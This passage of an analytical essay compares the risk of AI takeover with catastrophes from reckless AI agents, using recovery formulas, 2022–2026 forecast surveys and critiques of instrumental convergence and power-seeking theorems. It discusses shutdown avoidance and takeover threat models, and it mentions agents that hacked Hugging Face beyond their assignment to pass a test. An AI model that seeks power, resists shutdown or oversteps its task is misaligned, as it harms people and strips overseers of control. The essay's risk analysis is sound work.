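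The formula is true by definition, even if the things that make a catastrophe likely also make it hard to recover from. But it doesn't provide the numbers, and it doesn't separate losses caused by a catastrophe from losses that only come after one. If people rebuilt after an AI disaster and lost control to an unrelated AI system centuries later, that loss would still count toward *P* × *r*.

Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against treating *r* as a measure of safety, because preventing the more recoverable disasters can raise it. Suppose there is an 8% chance of a power grid disaster with an *r* of 1%, and a 2% chance of a pandemic with an *r* of 20%. If only one of them can happen, the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and the chance of permanent loss is 0.48%, so the combined *r* is 4.8%. Better protection for the grids then cuts the chance of a grid disaster to 2%. The chance of permanent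 loss falls to 0.42%, but *r* rises to 10.5%, because pandemics, which are harder to recover from, now make up half of the remaining chance of catastrophe.

### An illustrative comparison

Suppose there is a 10% chance this century that a reckless agent causes a global catastrophe, and a 5% chance of a takeover. Suppose also that every takeover is permanent. These figures are invented to show how the comparison works:

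| *r* for the reckless agent's disaster | Risk of permanent loss from it | Takeover risk (5 points) by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 percentage points | 25 times as large |
| 10% | 1 point | 5 times as large |
| 30% | 3 points | 1.7 times as large |
| 50% | 5 points | Equal |

The two risks are equal when *r* is the chance of takeover divided by the chance of the disaster, which here is 5% ÷ 10%, or 50%. If the disaster were four times as likely as takeover, the risks would be equal at an *r* of 25%. Someone who thinks takeover is more important therefore only has to believe that *r* is below this break-even point, not that recovery is nearly certain.

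### When recovery is incomplete

The table treats every recovery as complete, but a rebuilt civilisation could have worse governments or values. If recovered worlds lose a share *d* of the value their future would otherwise have had, the expected loss is:

*P* × (*r* + (1 − *r*) × *d*)

If *r* is 2% and *d* is 5%, the loss rises from 0.2 to about 0.7 points, which now measure the expected share of future value lost, not just the chance of losing everything. If takeover destroys all of the future's value, it is then about seven times as large a risk, instead of 25 times.

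For *d* to reach 5%, the harm would have to last, or the recovered civilisation would have to face a higher risk of losing its future later. A delay alone would not be enough, because a 1,000-year recovery would use up only a millionth of the billion years for which the Earth may stay habitable.

If the disaster made people more cautious, *d* could be negative. At about −2% the benefit would cancel out the risk of non-recovery, and at −5% the disaster would improve the long-term future on average. That would not make it acceptable, since the formula leaves out the deaths of at least 830 million people. Nobody knows the value of *d*, and moving it from −5% to 5% changes the result by about one point, more than raising *r* from 2% to 10% does.

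### Counting a later takeover once

A reckless agent's disaster could also make a takeover more likely. Suppose the chance of takeover is 4.5% in a world without such a disaster and 9.5% in a world that has had one. With a 10% chance of the disaster, the overall chance of takeover is:

(0.9 × 4.5%) + (0.1 × 9.5%) = 5%

The 5% in the earlier comparison would then already include the extra takeovers. Someone who also set *d* at 5% to represent the same danger would count about half a point twice and get a total of 5.7 points instead of the correct 5.2.

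There are at least three consistent ways to divide up the 5.2 points:

| How to sort the losses | Reckless disasters | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| By how the loss finally happens | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| By moving the extra takeovers to the disaster that caused them | 0.7 | 4.5 |
| By putting every loss in a world with a disaster under the disaster | 1.15 | 4.05 |

The last row follows the identity strictly, with *P* as the chance of a disaster caused by a reckless agent. The middle row is the most useful for deciding what prevention is worth, because preventing every reckless disaster would lower the total from 5.2 to 4.5, while preventing every takeover would lower it by 5 points. These reductions add up to more than the total risk because half a point of it comes from losses that require both a reckless disaster and a takeover, so preventing either would prevent those losses.

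### Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction in 2022

Forecasters have rarely estimated *r* directly, but some have estimated the probabilities of both catastrophe and extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humans died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The AI forecasts below come from a post by FRI and Rose Hadshar, and the nuclear ones from a companion post by FRI. The last column divides one median by the other.

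| Hazard and group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI, experts in the field | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Nuclear, experts in the field | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |

Both groups thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction. The AI figures include takeovers, which probably explains much of the difference. If a takeover had a 50% chance of killing everyone, and other AI catastrophes had about a 2% chance, as the superforecasters estimated for nuclear ones, then only a third of AI catastrophes would have to be takeovers for 18% of them to end in extinction.

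The nuclear ratios may therefore be a better guide to reckless agents. Forecasters doubted that a nuclear war would kill everyone because people in the Arctic or on isolated Pacific islands would be unlikely targets. A reckless agent wouldn't target them either. But the ratios still aren't estimates of *r*, because they leave out collapses that people survive but never recover from.

The ratios also change with the forecast date. For AI, the superforecasters' ratio was 1% for 2030 and 18% for 2100, which might mean they expected later systems to be better at taking over. But their nuclear ratio also rose about ninefold between those dates, so some of the increase may come from how people choose very small probabilities. Among the fifth of participants who best predicted other people's forecasts, the AI ratio for 2100 was 5% for superforecasters and 8% for experts, though there were only five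 experts in this group.

All of these figures are best treated as dated. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the first questions have since resolved, according to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did little to narrow the disagreement between the two sides.

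The expert samples were also small and unusual. Only 13 nuclear experts answered the nuclear questions. Commenters on FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* note that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also discuss a survey of the public in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. Experts and superforecasters may be less sensitive to wording, but nobody in that discussion knew by how much.

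### Newer surveys

FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that used nearly the same definition of catastrophe. The median expert gives a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly. The published highlights contain no forecast of extinction, so we can't use them to update the 2022 ratios. They also don't separate reckless agents from takeovers, and a takeover that killed few people wouldn't count as a catastrophe.

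For smaller disasters, the survey's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Infrastructure errors look much more like recklessness than takeover, but an event that kills 50 people is only weak evidence about one that kills a tenth of humanity.

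Definitions differ even more in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts. The experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years under current trends in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. "Catastrophic" in this study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so the result is less alarming than it sounds beside FRI's. A million people are about 0.01% of humanity, and civilisation would almost certainly recover from losing them.

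A 2023 survey asked AI researchers more directly about permanent loss. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so some must have given much higher estimates. The question covered every route to permanent loss, including a disaster caused by recklessness from which humanity never recovers, so the answers don't show how much of the 5% belongs to each route.

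### Doubts about instrumental convergence

The takeover side of the comparison could also be too high. Much of the case for it depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as power, help with so many goals that most capable agents will seek them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

1. Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
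2. A wide range of agents are likely to seek power.
3. They are likely to seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

The argument for takeover risk needs the third claim, but its defenders often argue only for the first. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

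Slight misalignment wouldn't be enough either. A system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would have no reason to disempower anyone. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a more dangerous case, in which a system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this, and it refused on moral grounds. He concludes that language models understand human values too well to make such crude mistakes.

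A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do during a task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face knowingly went beyond their assignment. But hacking a company to pass a test is far less extreme than disempowering humanity, so the incident supports concern about recklessness more than it supports the third claim.

Thorstad also examines an attempt by Alexander Turner and colleagues to prove mathematically that agents tend to seek power. They imagine an agent moving between states, each of which gives it some reward, and define the power of a state *s* as:

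Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from that state onwards, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being there now. *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent values later rewards, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1. The average covers many possible sets of rewards, so a state has high power if it is a good starting point for many different aims.

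Turner and colleagues prove that, for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, an agent does at least as well by keeping more options open. For example, suppose an agent can shut down, or stay on and choose between outcomes A and B. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown, A and B, and staying on is best in four of them. With more outcomes to choose from, staying on would be best even more often.

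Thorstad has three objections:

- **Avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity.** An agent could want to keep its options open so that it can save whales or help people.
- **The problem might be easy to fix.** Developers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. By the same mathematics, most agents would choose to enter. If a clever agent would instead realise that all these states are much the same, then counting options is a poor way to predict whether it would avoid shutdown.
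- **Shuffled values reveal little about an agent's actual values.** Someone who meets an old woman crossing the street could rob, blackmail or murder her, but the number of terrible options doesn't make a decent person more likely to choose one. Training is also meant to make some values much more likely than others.

These objections are strong reasons not to treat the theorem as proof that takeover is likely, but they are much weaker evidence that it is unlikely. Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish the third claim. Takeover also doesn't require most agents to seek that much power. One sufficiently capable system might be enough, and training can go wrong in ways that a theorem about shuffled rewards doesn't cover.

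Thorstad's doubts apply less to reckless agents, which don't have to decide that their goals justify disempowering humanity to cause a catastrophe. If models understand human values as well as he thinks, they should also be less reckless, but understanding that a side effect is bad won't help an agent that fails to foresee it.

Carlsmith's 2021 estimates give an idea of how much these doubts could matter. He put the overall chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. Two of his steps depend partly on instrumental convergence: the third, that safe systems would be much harder to build, and the fourth, that some systems would seek power in very damaging ways. He gave them chances of 40% and 65%, each given the earlier steps. If Thorstad's objections persuaded someone to halve both figures and leave the rest alone, the overall estimate would fall to about 1.25%. Against a 10% chance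 of a reckless agent's disaster, the break-even value of *r* would then drop from 50% to 12.5%. At an *r* of 2%, takeover would still be the larger risk by a factor of about six.

### How ethics changes the answer

So far the comparison has measured only the loss of the future, and Parfit's two wars show how much that choice matters. If the chance of never recovering from the war that kills 99% of people is *r*, going from peace to that war loses a share *r* of the future on average, and going from that war to one that kills everyone loses the remaining 1 − *r*. Leaving aside the deaths themselves, Parfit is right that the second difference is greater as long as *r* is below 50%. It is nine times as great when *r* is 10%, and 49 times as great when *r* is 2%.

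A view that counts only people alive today reverses his ranking. With 8.3 billion people, the first war kills about 8.2 billion. The second kills 83 million more, so the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times as great as the difference between the two wars.

On the same view, takeover outweighs the other risks by less. If a takeover would kill everyone, a 5% chance of one means 415 million expected deaths. A 10% chance that a reckless agent causes a disaster that kills one billion people means 100 million. The takeover risk is then about four times as bad, compared with 25 times on the existential measure at an *r* of 2%. If the reckless disaster killed half of humanity instead, the two risks would be equally bad.

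A takeover might not kill everyone, however. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that about half of the people alive would die on average, and considers literal extinction unlikely. With that figure, takeover would cause only about twice as many expected deaths as the reckless disaster. The post suggests that, on typical worldviews, whether the expected share of deaths is 25% or 90% probably shouldn't change anyone's actions much. That is reasonable for someone who cares mainly about the long-term future, which a takeover could ruin in either case. But for someone who counts only deaths among people alive today, takeover would be nearly four times as bad as the reckless disaster at 90% and about equally bad at 25%.

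Counting deaths alone leaves out other things people alive today care about, such as whether they would live under AI rule or in the poverty that would follow a collapse. The date also matters, because most of them will have died of other causes before the end of the century. On this view, a disaster of either kind would count for much less in 2090 than in 2030.

Other ethical views could reduce the loss from takeover further. Thorstad mentions that humanity's successors might be wiser and more numerous than humans. If a world run by AI kept a quarter of the future's value, takeover's 5 points would become 3.75. But how much value it kept would depend on what the AI systems valued and whether their lives were worth living. Winning a struggle for power would not be evidence that they had good values or lives worth living.

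A larger risk also doesn't automatically deserve more of any extra funding. FRI and Hadshar note that a risk's size makes no difference to what people should do if nobody can reduce it, and that it matters how much others already spend on reducing it. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but they gave AI the largest share of a hypothetical extra $10,000.

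Suppose one project could halve the chance of a disaster caused by a reckless agent, and another at the same cost could reduce the chance of takeover by a fiftieth. If *r* is 2%, each would lower existential risk by 0.1 percentage points. If we count only people alive today, and takeover kills everyone, the first project would prevent 50 million expected deaths and the second about 8 million.
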